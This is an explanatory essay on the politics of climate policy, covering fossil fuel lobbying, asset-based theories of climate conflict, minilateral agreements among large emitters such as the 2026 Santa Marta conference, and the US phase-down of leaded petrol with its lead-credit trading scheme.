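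These totals do not show who opposed climate policy. Organisations do not have to disclose which side they took (Axios, 2025), and search terms such as "renewable energy" also pick up supporters. Brulle cites a study which found that, in 2009 and 2010, utilities with large gas-fired capacity lobbied for climate legislation and those with a lot of coal lobbied against it. Another study found that companies with very high or very low emissions lobbied most, while those in between had less to gain or lose.

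The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure the effect of lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill. They estimated how much value each listed company would gain or lose if the bill became law, and compared this with its lobbying. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, reports that the expected winners spent more than the losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent.

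emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, puts the expected cost to society of those 13 percentage points at $60 billion. The calculation therefore values the bill at about $460 billion (60 ÷ 0.13). The estimate depends on a statistical model of a single bill that failed, so the exact figures are uncertain. The advantage of the losers is more plausible because it fits other research. Brulle cites a study of 98 policy issues in which the amount of money on each side had little consistent effect, but defenders of existing policy had a strong advantage. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill.

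Under the Montreal Protocol, this advantage worked against producers who wanted to delay. Once the treaty existed and the EPA had issued allowances, opponents needed a new law or agreement to stop the phase-out.

### What the companies stood to lose

CFC makers and fossil fuel companies could both organise, but they wanted different things because they had different amounts to lose.

| | CFC makers | Investor-owned oil companies | State oil companies |
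|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue at stake | 2% at DuPont, about 0.5% at Hoechst | Nearly all | Nearly all, and often much of the government's budget |
| Substitute to sell | New gases at five to ten times the price | Renewable power and biofuels, with many competitors | Usually the same, with less experience |
| Who would enforce a limit | An independent government | An independent government that earns tax from the company | The company's owner |

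Colgan, Green and Hale, in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), explain this difference by the kind of property each side owns. They call oil fields, coal mines and cattle farms "climate-forcing" assets, because using them causes warming. Coastal property, fisheries and farms in dry regions are "climate-vulnerable". Climate policy reduces the value of climate-forcing assets, and warming reduces the value of climate-vulnerable ones. They call a conflict existential, rather than an ordinary dispute over how much each side gets, when a policy could wipe out something its owner cannot replace.

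An oil company's reserves, drilling technology and refineries are worth little in any other business. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that meeting the Paris goal of limiting warming to 2°C could make $4 trillion of fossil fuel assets worthless. If so, reducing the chance of such a policy by one percentage point would be worth $40 billion to the owners. That is about 20 times all the spending on climate lobbying that Brulle counted over 17 years, so even very inefficient lobbying would be profitable.

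Oil companies that move into solar panels or wind farms have much less of an advantage than DuPont had in CFC substitutes. Dozens of manufacturers already sell solar panels cheaply, and in wind farms oil companies compete with utilities. BP spent several years expanding its low-carbon business, then announced in February 2025 that it would cut planned spending on it by more than $5 billion a year and increase spending on oil and gas. The best-known exception is the Danish company Ørsted, which sold its oil and gas fields in 2017 and became one of the largest builders of offshore wind farms.

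Ørsted is also majority state-owned, so state ownership does not by itself make a company resist climate policy. But Denmark did not depend on Ørsted for most of its public revenue. Saudi Arabia's government and its sovereign wealth fund own nearly all of Saudi Aramco, and oil provides more than half of the state's income. Norway has both a large state oil company and comparatively strong climate policies. Colgan and colleagues attribute this partly to Norway putting its oil income into a sovereign wealth fund that can invest in anything.

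Fossil fuel companies also seek support where they have assets to protect. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) finds that their political advertisements on social media seem to target people who live near those assets.

### The dispute over a roadmap at COP30

In 2023 governments agreed in principle to move away from fossil fuels in energy systems. At the COP30 climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for doing so, but major fossil fuel producers blocked it. InfluenceMap found that governments opposed to the roadmap controlled 17 of the 20 largest producers on its list.

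Earth.Org's *32 Fossil Fuel Companies Responsible for Half of Global CO2 Emissions* (2026) lists nine of these governments: Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, Iran, the United Arab Emirates, Algeria, Iraq, Qatar and India. The other three producers were Shell, Chevron and ExxonMobil. The nine governments are a smaller group than the two dozen firms that made CFCs, and they could block decisions without persuading anyone because the UN climate talks decide by consensus. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote if they cannot all agree.

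The overlap between governments that own the producers and governments that opposed the roadmap does not prove that the companies decided their governments' positions. A country with large oil reserves would lose export income whether its oil company was private or public. China and India import most of their oil, and their large state producers are mainly coal companies that supply domestic power stations. These two governments may have been more concerned with keeping electricity cheap and protecting mining jobs than with export income.

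### Free-riding or domestic conflict

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the main conflict over climate policy is within countries, between groups that would gain from it and groups that would lose, and that a country's policy depends on which side is stronger. They reject the usual explanation among economists and diplomats, which is that climate policy is weak because countries free-ride, each waiting for the others to cut emissions.

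They reason that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would make their policies depend on what other countries did, and would do little without a treaty that punished cheating. They argue that neither prediction fits the record. For example, the European Union started its emissions trading system in 2005, although the United States had rejected Kyoto and China had no target.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, defend the collective action model against this argument. A simple version of the model shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose there are *n* equal countries, and each gains *b* dollars for every tonne of CO2 that any of them cuts. If a country cuts *q* tonnes, the last tonne costs it *c* × *q* dollars. Then:

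- a country acting alone cuts *b* / *c* tonnes;
- if all the countries acted for their joint benefit, each would cut *n* × *b* / *c* tonnes.

If ten countries each gain $10 from every tonne of emissions cut, a country acting alone stops cutting when the next tonne costs $10. Cutting that tonne would be worth $100 to the ten countries together, so each makes only a tenth of the cuts that would be best for the group. Each country still makes some cuts without a treaty, and it doesn't retaliate by cutting less if another country stops, because its own benefit is still $10 a tonne. Aklin and Mildenberger count this behaviour as evidence against free-riding, but countries that free ride can behave this way too.

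Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that their critics' own view still lacked evidence. The European example does not refute the model, but because the model allows for both action and inaction, it needs some other test.

One such test is how a government reacts when other countries cut emissions. A free rider wants those cuts, because it benefits without making its own. Saudi Arabia has instead worked to weaken the UN scientific panel's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, which Colgan and colleagues interpret as obstruction. Other countries' cuts would reduce demand for its main export. Oil exporters' opposition to the COP30 roadmap fits the same explanation. This is strong evidence about exporters but weaker evidence about countries that import their fuel.

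Free-riding can also matter because voters believe it happens. Prakash (2026), in *Climate Change, Governance Failures, and Public Administration*, argues that international and domestic obstacles reinforce each other. Kyoto exempted China, which became the largest emitter in 2006 and by 2019 emitted more than all the industrial countries combined. American opponents of climate policy could then argue that cuts at home would be unfair and pointless, which Prakash calls the "China excuse". The coalition made the same argument in its 1997 slogan. Its members had their own reasons to oppose a treaty, but they chose this argument because they expected it to persuade others.

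Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested how people respond to other countries' promises with three experiments in ten large emitters. Unconditional pledges increased support in other countries for ambitious policy, but pledges to act only if others did too had no such effect. People therefore seem to care what other countries do, as the free-riding view assumes, but the bargaining that this view recommends did not increase their support.

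E-International Relations' *Asset Revaluation and Beyond* welcomes the asset theory's attention to political conflict but considers its model too narrow. Colgan and colleagues accept that culture and identity also affect people's views. Many owners have interests on both sides, such as those with an oil rig in a hurricane zone, and the theory does not say precisely when one interest will outweigh the other.

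### Companies that backed carbon pricing

Some large companies have supported limits on carbon. In 2007 several of them, including BP's American arm and DuPont, joined environmental groups in the US Climate Action Partnership to call for a national cap on emissions. Jacob Grumbach, a political scientist cited by Brulle, noticed that some members also belonged to a coal industry coalition that opposed such laws. He concluded that these companies wanted no law, but wanted to influence the details if one became inevitable. Their lobbying for a cap ended once legislation was no longer a threat.

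ExxonMobil backed a proposed American carbon tax in 2017, and Colgan and colleagues see this as a way to avoid costlier regulation. In 2021 Greenpeace reporters secretly recorded an Exxon lobbyist saying that the tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. Exxon's chief executive said the remarks did not represent the company's position.

DuPont had also supported a CFC treaty partly to avoid stricter American rules, but in its case the threat of those rules remained. Conditional support from industry can lead to a law if governments keep up the threat until it passes.

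### Compensation for coal regions

The Multilateral Fund paid Chinese and Indian companies to close their CFC factories, and a government could pay the owners and workers of coal mines in the same way. Colgan and colleagues argue that scholars and environmentalists neglected this option for too long. They describe Bełchatów, a Polish town of about 60,000 people whose mine and power stations employ 8,000 and generate 20 percent of the country's electricity. Money alone might not settle a dispute there, because coal is also part of the town's identity. The town venerates St Barbara, the patron saint of miners, and its logo is an "on" button.

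In Spain, the government and the mining unions agreed in October 2018 to close most of the remaining coal mines, with €250 million for early retirement, retraining and investment in the mining regions. Only a little over 1,000 workers were affected, which made negotiation easier.

Germany's agreement was much larger. A 2020 law requires the country to stop burning coal for power by 2038 and offers up to €40 billion to coal regions, plus €4.35 billion to RWE and LEAG, the two main operators of plants burning lignite (brown coal). The regional aid equals roughly €2 million for each of the lignite industry's direct jobs, which numbered about 20,000, and is more than ten times what the Multilateral Fund had paid to all developing countries by 2012.

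Like China's CFC closures, these agreements involved a few owners, a known number of plants, and a government willing to pay. Oil exporters would need far more compensation. Saudi Arabia earns roughly $200 billion a year from oil exports, so the Multilateral Fund's first two decades of spending would replace about five days of that income. No group of countries has offered oil exporters anything close to full compensation.

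### Clean energy companies and the reversals of 2025 and 2026

Colgan and colleagues expect the balance of power to shift as fossil fuel assets lose value and owners of other assets organise. Jessica Green argues in *Existential Politics* that owners of clean energy assets are still fewer and politically weaker than owners of fossil fuel assets, and that governments should use tax, finance and trade rules to create more of them. Clean energy and electrification now attract nearly twice as much investment worldwide as fossil fuels, according to Christiana Figueres, a former head of the UN climate secretariat quoted by Inside Climate News.

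The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised wind, solar, batteries and electric vehicles in the United States, tested whether a climate policy can create supporters strong enough to defend it. In the second quarter of 2025 the American Clean Power Association spent $3.8 million on lobbying, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to The Daily Climate's *Renewable energy lobbyists spend millions to fight GOP rollback of climate incentives*. Congress still repealed or phased out most of the tax credits that July, though companies kept some provisions, including the right to sell their credits.

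Oil and gas companies won even though they spent less on lobbying than before. They spent $38 million in the first quarter of 2025, down from $44 million a year earlier (Jonas, 2025, *Oil and gas lobbying reached $38 million in early 2025*). Renewable energy companies spent $19.1 million that quarter, about half as much, and lost even though they increased their spending to $21.7 million in the next quarter (The Fulcrum, 2025). The change of government in January 2025 explains the result better than the lobbying budgets do.

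Transparency International U.S.'s *How Fossil Fuel Industry Influence Continues to Erode U.S. Climate Policy* (2025) notes that the American Petroleum Institute lobbied that year for gas exports, offshore drilling and faster permits, while the administration opened more areas to drilling and weakened environmental reviews and methane rules. The timing is consistent with industry influence, but President Trump had campaigned on expanding drilling and might have done the same without the lobbying.

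The industry spends more on lobbying where it faces a greater threat. In California, oil and gas companies spent over $17 million in the first half of 2026, including a record $10.3 million in the first quarter, according to Grist. Much of the money went to fighting bills that would have made the companies pay for damage from climate change.

Consumers played a larger part in Canada's reversal. In March 2025 Mark Carney, a former central banker known for his work on climate finance, became prime minister and abolished the carbon charge on household fuels within hours. The government had returned most of the money to households through rebates, but voters blamed the charge for high energy prices. Prakash cites the decision as evidence that a carbon tax can be efficient and still fail politically. Carney kept the separate carbon price on large industrial emitters, which are far fewer than households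 and do not pay it at the petrol station.

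## Climate agreements among the largest emitting states

Greenhouse gases come from billions of homes, farms and vehicles, but a few governments have authority over most emissions. China released 29.5 percent of the world total in 2025, the United States 11.1 percent and India 8.3 percent, according to Argus Media. Some political scientists have argued that the largest emitters should make a deal among themselves, outside or alongside a universal treaty, instead of waiting for nearly 200 countries to agree. They call this a minilateral agreement.

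### How few states account for most emissions

The table adds up national shares, with each EU member counted separately. The figures for all greenhouse gases use the country totals in *The 2025 emissions data* (Schulz and Bozesan, 2026), which reproduces EDGAR's estimates. The figures for fossil CO2 use EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025).

| Largest emitting states | Share of all greenhouse gases, 2025 | Share of fossil CO2, 2024 |
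|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 49% | 53% |
| Top 10 | 66% | 69% |
| Top 20 | At least 75% | 79% |

International ships and flights release another 3 percent of fossil CO2, which no national total includes.

CFC production was more concentrated than fossil CO2 emissions are. In 1986 the European Economic Community and the United States made 81 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the industry's accountants recorded. Those accounts left out the Soviet bloc. If the bloc's output was still at the 1981 estimate, these two negotiating parties made about 70 percent of the world total. Covering 70 percent of fossil CO2 emissions takes eight parties, even with the EU counted as one: China, the United States, India, the EU, Russia, Japan, Iran and Indonesia.

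Eight governments is still a small number, but each would then have to regulate its own emitters. In the United States that would mean about 2,100 control points for fossil fuels, compared with five CFC producers in 1986.

### The case for small groups

The journalist and former Venezuelan minister Moisés Naím popularised the idea in *Minilateralism*, a 2009 article in Foreign Policy. He proposed inviting to negotiations the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible effect on a problem. For climate change he put that number at about 20, because the top 20 polluters released 75 percent of greenhouse gases. The top 20's share has hardly changed since.

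The political scientist David Victor made a more detailed case in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). He argued that diplomats had wrongly modeled climate agreements on environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, with targets and timetables for every country. He thought trade negotiations were a better model because climate policy affects whole economies. The world trade system began in 1947 with tariff deals among 23 countries and later admitted others. In Victor's scheme, a few large emitters would each offer policies they could carry out and say how much more they would do if the others did more too.

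Robert Falkner's *A Minilateral Solution for Global Climate Change?* (2016) distinguishes three claims that advocates of minilateral agreements often treat as one: that small groups make bargaining easier, that they can reserve benefits for members, and that they give great powers recognition.

The simplest argument for an agreement among the largest emitters is that fewer parties can bargain more easily. Eight parties have 28 bilateral relationships to settle, while 195 have 18,915. Falkner doubted that smaller numbers would achieve much by themselves, because the UN talks already use small closed groups to settle difficult points, and those groups also deadlock when their members want different things.

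Benefits reserved for members address a different problem, that a country can gain more by staying out. In the earlier example of ten equal countries, each gains $10 from every tonne that anyone cuts. Suppose a country's first tonne costs it $1 to cut and each further tonne costs $1 more than the last, so cutting *q* tonnes costs about *q*²/2 dollars. A country acting alone cuts 10 tonnes. If four countries agree to act for their joint benefit, each counts the gains to all four and cuts 40 tonnes.

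| Countries in the deal | Cut by each member (tonnes) | World total (tonnes) | Net gain per member | Net gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | $950 |
| 2 | 20 | 120 | $1,000 | $1,150 |
| 3 | 30 | 160 | $1,150 | $1,550 |
| 4 | 40 | 220 | $1,400 | $2,150 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | $5,000 | – |

A member of a group of four gains $1,400, but it would gain $1,550 as an outsider to a group of three, so it leaves. A member of a group of three gains $1,150 whether it stays or leaves. The agreement therefore settles at about three countries, which cut world emissions by 160 tonnes out of a possible 1,000.

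A tariff that costs each outsider $200 changes the result. A country that leaves the group of four then ends up with $1,350 and would be better off staying. Holding all ten countries together takes a penalty of more than $3,150 per outsider. The economist William Nordhaus tested such tariffs with a model of the world economy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would adopt a common carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. He found that low tariffs could hold together a large group with a modest carbon price, but that participation fell sharply as the carbon price rose.

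The Montreal Protocol's trade ban was a credible penalty partly because the banned goods were a small part of world trade. A tariff on everything China or the United States sells would cost the countries imposing it far more, and the target could retaliate.

Falkner's third claim is that great powers may accept extra duties if other countries recognise their special status, as the UN Charter does by giving five states permanent seats on the Security Council. China and India had long resisted calls to act like rich countries, and a small forum could give them an equal say in writing the rules. Falkner thought this could help restore support for the UN process, but he did not expect small groups to overcome the basic conflicts of interest over climate policy.

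### Objections to small groups

A deal loses some authority when it leaves countries out, especially those that suffer most from warming. At the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, about two dozen leaders drafted an accord, and the United States settled its final terms with China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela and several other countries objected in the closing session, so the conference "took note" of the text instead of adopting it. Most governments later endorsed the accord, however, and the UN talks adopted much of its content in 2010. The episode suggests that a small group can draft an agreement but needs the larger body's consent before other countries will treat it as a rule.

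Limits inside a group can also move production outside it. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 25 modelling studies of this effect, known as carbon leakage. For every 100 tonnes that a group of countries cut, emissions elsewhere typically rose by 5 to 25 tonnes, with an average of 14. Charging importers for the carbon in their goods lowered the average to 6 tonnes, and the EU began charging for some imports in this way in 2026. Leakage of this size offsets only part of a small group's cuts, but the models cover average industries, and leakage can be much higher in exposed ones such as steel and aluminium.

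A more serious difficulty is that the largest emitters differ most in what they want. Schulz and Bozesan report emissions of 17.5 tonnes per person in the United States in 2025, 11.1 in China and 3.1 in India. An equal percentage cut would still leave the average Indian emitting less than a fifth as much as the average American. China and India import most of their oil, while Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia depend on exporting it. These five states are among the ten largest emitters and release 46 percent of greenhouse gases. Inside Climate News lists all five as opponents of the COP30 roadmap, though Dunne (2026) reports in *Santa Marta* that China and India reject the description.

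An agreement that leaves out the largest emitters can be easier to reach, but it covers fewer emissions. The G20 includes most of these states. Its members, excluding the African Union, release 77 percent of global greenhouse gases, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. They meet every year but are not collectively on course to meet their own 2030 targets.

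### What six initiatives agreed and achieved

Since 2005, governments have tried several kinds of groups outside the formal UN negotiations. The shares below are sums of national figures from EDGAR, except the methane share.

| Initiative | Participants | Share of world fossil CO2 | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Partnership, 2005 | United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia | 52% (2005) | Technology projects with industry |
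| Major Economies Forum, 2009 | 16 countries and the EU | 77% (2024) | Regular talks among leaders and ministers |
| US–China announcement, 2014 | 2 countries | 44% (2015) | A national target for each |
| Global Methane Pledge, 2021 | About 160 countries | About half of methane | A joint 30 percent cut in methane by 2030 |
| Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, 2025 | China, the EU, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Mexico and others | At least 44% (2024) | Work on common accounting rules |
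| Santa Marta conference, 2026 | 57, including the EU | About 17% (2024) | Voluntary national plans |

The Asia-Pacific Partnership came closest to Naím's idea, since its six original members produced about half of the world's emissions. Neither the United States nor Australia had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and critics saw the partnership as a way to avoid it. Its members set no emissions targets. In eight task forces, officials and companies shared ways to run coal plants, steelworks, cement kilns and other industrial sites more efficiently. Canada joined in 2007, and the partnership closed in 2011. The original members' fossil CO2 emissions rose by 32 percent between 2005 and 2015, mostly in China and India. Some projects may have saved energy, but the partnership did not require anyone to use the more efficient methods.

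President Obama set up the Major Economies Forum in March 2009, building on meetings that President Bush had started in 2007. That July its leaders recognised the scientific view that warming should not exceed 2°C, which helped get that limit into the Copenhagen accord. They could not agree to halve world emissions by 2050, because China and India feared that a global goal would imply limits on them. The forum also led to the Clean Energy Ministerial, a yearly meeting of energy ministers that has outlasted it. The forum's meetings stopped under President Trump and resumed under President Biden, which fits Falkner's view that small forums help governments talk but depend on those governments being willing to.

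In November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. China would try to stop its CO2 emissions rising by about 2030 and raise the share of energy from non-fossil sources to about 20 percent. This was the most productive of the small-group deals, since China had never accepted a date for a peak. Negotiators also used its wording on how duties should vary with national circumstances in the Paris Agreement, which settled a dispute that had blocked the UN talks for years.

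American fossil CO2 emissions were 21 percent below the 2005 level in 2024, but the country's greenhouse gas emissions rose by 2.2 percent in 2025, the largest absolute increase of any country, according to EDGAR's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026). The United States therefore almost certainly missed its target. Chinese fossil CO2 emissions grew by 22 percent between 2015 and 2024, as the deal allowed, and the country's greenhouse gas emissions were almost flat in 2025. Non-fossil sources supplied nearly 20 percent of China's energy by 2024, six years ahead of the target date. The announcement may have caused little of this, because China had chosen a target close to what its planners already expected and had its own reasons to build solar panels and nuclear plants.

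The United States and the EU launched the Global Methane Pledge at the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. Participants promised to work towards cutting world methane emissions by at least 30 percent from 2020 levels by 2030, but the pledge assigns no country a share of the cut. China, India and Russia, three of the largest methane emitters, did not join. According to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, a page from the Austrian research institute IIASA, an October 2026 study found that governments' methane plans could lower world emissions by 11 percent over the decade if carried out in full. That is a little over a third of the promised cut. Many countries did join, and many of them could plug leaks cheaply, so the lack of national obligations weakens the pledge as much as the absence of large emitters does.

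Brazil launched the coalition on carbon markets in November 2025, around the COP30 summit. Its members include China and the EU, which run the world's two largest carbon trading systems. The founding declaration commits members to work on compatible methods for measuring emissions and counting credits, but it sets no common carbon price. In 2025 an EU allowance cost roughly ten times as much as a Chinese one, so a steelmaker in China paid far less for its emissions than one in Germany. Common accounting would make it easier to compare what the two pay and to agree on border charges, which these governments also disagree about.

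### The Santa Marta conference

Colombia and the Netherlands took the opposite approach to Naím's. After the roadmap away from fossil fuels failed at COP30, they invited countries that had supported the idea to a conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, from 24 to 29 April 2026. The guests included fossil fuel producers such as Norway, Canada, Brazil, Nigeria, Angola and Australia. Of the 57 participants, 27 sent ministers, deputy ministers or ambassadors, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

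The hosts did not invite China, the United States, Russia or India. Colombia's environment minister, Irene Vélez Torres, wanted a "coalition of the willing" and no repeat of the COP30 debates. The four countries released 58 percent of the world's fossil CO2 in 2024. The participants accounted for about a third of the world economy but only a sixth of those emissions.

Delegates disagreed about which countries should have been invited. Panama's envoy, Juan Carlos Monterrey Gómez, supported starting with countries that wanted to act. Rachel Kyte, Britain's climate envoy, said that China "has to be part of this equation". One observer told Dunne that the hosts had been too cautious and should have invited countries such as Indonesia. The hosts were also somewhat inconsistent, inviting Tanzania even though it had opposed the roadmap.

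Ministers met in closed sessions, a dozen at a time, without a text to negotiate, and they liked the format. The conference produced a programme of work. One group of countries will help others draft national plans for leaving fossil fuels, another will examine subsidies and debt, and a third will look at trade in goods that take a lot of fossil fuel to make. Participation is voluntary. France published its own plan at the meeting. The outcome did not include a proposal for a binding treaty on fossil fuels, which 18 countries support.

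Parolin (2026), in *Colombia gets ball rolling on fossil fuel shift talks*, reported that the conference brought no new commitments to phase out oil, gas or coal. He cites Colombian officials' estimate that the participants pump about a fifth of the world's oil and burn a third. If they cut their output by a tenth, world supply would at first fall by 2 percent. With the elasticities in the earlier example, other producers would replace roughly two-thirds of that, and world oil consumption would fall by less than 1 percent. Cutting their own consumption would have more effect, which would lower the price and give outsiders less reason to drill, though outsiders would burn some of the cheaper oil.

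Colombia, the coalition's founder, withdrew within seven months, after Abelardo de la Espriella became president in August 2026 having promised to revive oil and gas exploration. PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reported in November that Ireland and Tuvalu were taking over and planned a second conference for July 2027. Colombia's new environment minister argued that the previous limits on gas had caused shortages and pushed some industries to dirtier fuels. The hosts had selected members by their current governments' views, which an election could change.

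### Few states and few firms

A few states can play the role in climate negotiations that a few firms played in regulating CFCs. The 2014 US-China announcement showed that two leaders could settle a question that had divided the UN talks for two decades. States can also check one another's fossil CO2 emissions reasonably well using fuel records.

An agreement among a few governments does not solve the problem of making many emitters comply. President Obama made a climate deal with Xi in 2014, but he did not control the American power companies whose emissions he needed to cut. To meet the US promise, his administration wrote the Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut CO2 from power stations to 32 percent below the 2005 level by 2030. States and coal companies sued, the Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. Power companies still reached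 the 32 percent cut in 2019, mainly because gas and renewable power had become cheaper than coal. The price of gas contributed more to the cut than the deal did.

The EPA could regulate the few CFC producers directly, and DuPont's investment in substitutes gave the company a reason to continue the phase-out regardless of who was president. Colombia and the United States had no comparable investment in their climate promises when their governments changed.

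China is a partial exception. The state owns its largest coal and power companies and can order them to close plants, so an agreement with Beijing is closer to an agreement with the emitters themselves. But the government had trouble controlling even its CFC makers, which were far fewer, and fossil fuels employ millions of Chinese workers.

The United States and China had more success with HFCs, which few companies make. An understanding between Obama and Xi in 2013 helped lead to binding limits under the Montreal Protocol three years later. The two governments' rivalry was no milder, but each could carry out its side by regulating a few chemical plants. Proposals for small-group deals on AI rest on a similar hope that few states and companies are involved.

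## Leaded petrol, PCBs and sulfur dioxide

CFC makers were few, but they also had substitutes to sell and earned little from CFCs, so their case alone cannot show how much the number of firms mattered. Three other pollutants combine these features differently. A handful of companies made the lead additive for the world's petrol, and the last large one earned most of its income from it. One American company made nearly all of the country's PCBs, toxic liquids used in electrical equipment, and earned little from them. Sulfur dioxide is a by-product of burning coal, and a small group of power stations released much of it.

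### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead stops "knock", the premature ignition of fuel in an engine's cylinders. A few grams, a penny's worth, raised the octane rating of a gallon of petrol, which measures its resistance to knock. The lead left through the exhaust. Lead lowers children's intelligence and raises adults' blood pressure.

In 1974 four companies made the entire American supply of lead additives: DuPont (38 percent), Ethyl (34 percent), PPG (16 percent) and Nalco (12 percent). They sold the additives to about 150 refining companies, whose customers drove more than 100 million vehicles. DuPont was also the country's largest maker of CFCs.

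The makers of tetraethyl lead defended it for half a century. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up Ethyl in 1924, and that October five workers at a Standard plant died within a week from making the additive. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, describes how the companies then argued that no alternative existed. The General Motors researcher Thomas Midgley told chemists in 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, although his own laboratory had found other additives that worked and racing drivers already used alcohol blends. The claim was therefore false, though the alternatives may have cost more. The US Public Health Service decided in 1926 that the diluted additive posed no immediate danger, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

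The first effective limit on leaded petrol came through the design of cars. From the 1975 model year, carmakers met new exhaust standards by fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The EPA made carmakers build fuel inlets too narrow for a leaded nozzle and made all but the smallest petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. So a few carmakers could change what millions of drivers bought, though only as fast as people replaced their cars.

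Leaded petrol cost about 7 cents a gallon less at the pump, so some drivers got round the rule by widening the fuel inlet or using a funnel. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) cites this "fuel switching", together with engine tampering, as a major reason the EPA decided to take nearly all the lead out at the refinery.

| From | Most lead a large refinery could use, on average over a quarter | Petrol counted |
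|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 grams a gallon, then 0.5 after a year | Leaded and unleaded together |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams a gallon | Leaded only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams a gallon | Leaded only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams a gallon | Leaded only |
| January 1996 | None | All petrol for road vehicles |

The 1982 change was stricter than it looks because refineries could no longer include unleaded petrol when averaging their lead content. Under the old rule, a refinery that made equal amounts of leaded and unleaded petrol could put 1 gram of lead in each leaded gallon and still average 0.5. As its unleaded sales grew, it could put even more lead in each leaded gallon.

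The United States nearly loosened its limits on lead in petrol in the early 1980s. In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the rules, and the additive makers argued that they were unnecessary because lead was disappearing anyway. A director of the Lead Industries Association said that relaxing them would save "billions of dollars in the balance of payments", according to the Cry Wolf Project. Small refiners also wanted relief, and most refiners at first agreed, but several large ones had already bought equipment to make high-octane petrol without much lead. Newell and Rogers (2003) explain in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* that these firms saw an advantage in keeping the rules and ending the exemptions for smaller rivals. New evidence from the Centers for Disease Control on lead's effects also made loosening the rules harder to defend. In October 1982 the EPA tightened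 the programme instead. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, calls this reversal surprising because many of these refiners had opposed regulation since the 1920s.

### Trading lead credits

To soften the new limits, the EPA let refineries average their lead use with one another. Suppose two refineries each make 10 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter, so each may use 11 million grams of lead at the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon. Replacing a gram of lead costs Refinery A 1 cent and Refinery B 4 cents. If A uses only 8 million grams and sells the spare 3 million to B at 2 cents each, A makes $30,000 after replacing the lead, and B saves $60,000. Together they still use 22 million grams.

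In 1985 refineries could also save credits for later. *Vehicle Emissions* (1986), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, gives the example of a refinery that made 100,000 gallons of petrol that spring. It could use 110,000 grams of lead, and if it used 100,000 it banked the other 10,000. In the summer the limit fell to 0.5 grams a gallon, so making 50,000 gallons entitled it to 25,000 grams, and its savings raised that to 35,000.

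In January 1983, an appeals court doubted that an untested market would develop fast enough to help small refiners, according to ELR's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). But trading grew from about 7 percent of all lead in the third quarter of 1983 to over 50 percent in the second quarter of 1987. Refineries banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the 9.1 billion the EPA had forecast. At the going price of 2 to 5 cents a gram, they were worth $210 million to $530 million.

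The small number of additive makers helped the EPA check refineries' lead use, because each refinery reported its purchases and each maker reported its sales. GAO compared the two sets of figures for 128 refineries in one quarter of 1985. The figures agreed for 80 refineries. Another 37 had reported buying more than the makers reported selling them, and only 11 had reported buying less, as a refinery would if it were hiding lead use. EPA officials attributed many of the differences to timing.

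The EPA had no comparable check on the number of gallons. The Department of Energy collected production figures from refineries, but could not share them with the EPA because of its confidentiality policy. Employees at one refinery exaggerated its output for a year, which let it use about 300 million grams too much lead. At 1.1 grams a gallon, they must have invented roughly 270 million gallons. The company discovered the fraud itself.

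The rule also created new sources to monitor. Because the limit was a ratio of lead to petrol, anyone who diluted leaded petrol could earn credits. A service station that mixed 1,000 gallons of alcohol into 9,000 gallons of petrol containing 1.1 grams of lead a gallon was allowed 11,000 grams of lead in the mixture but used only 9,900. It could sell the remaining 1,100 grams of credits for at most about $55. By the start of 1985, 300 of these blenders were reporting trades, and a year later there were 600, compared with about 250 ordinary refineries.

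GAO found errors in 35 percent of the 374 reports it sampled, and by June 1986 the EPA had not taken action against anyone for breaking the banking rules. The agency had expected a few large refiners to commit most violations, but small firms with few credits committed most of them. Auditors then went into the refineries, and in 1987 the EPA issued 17 notices of violation with proposed penalties of more than $54 million, compared with 71 notices and $17.8 million in all the years up to 1986.

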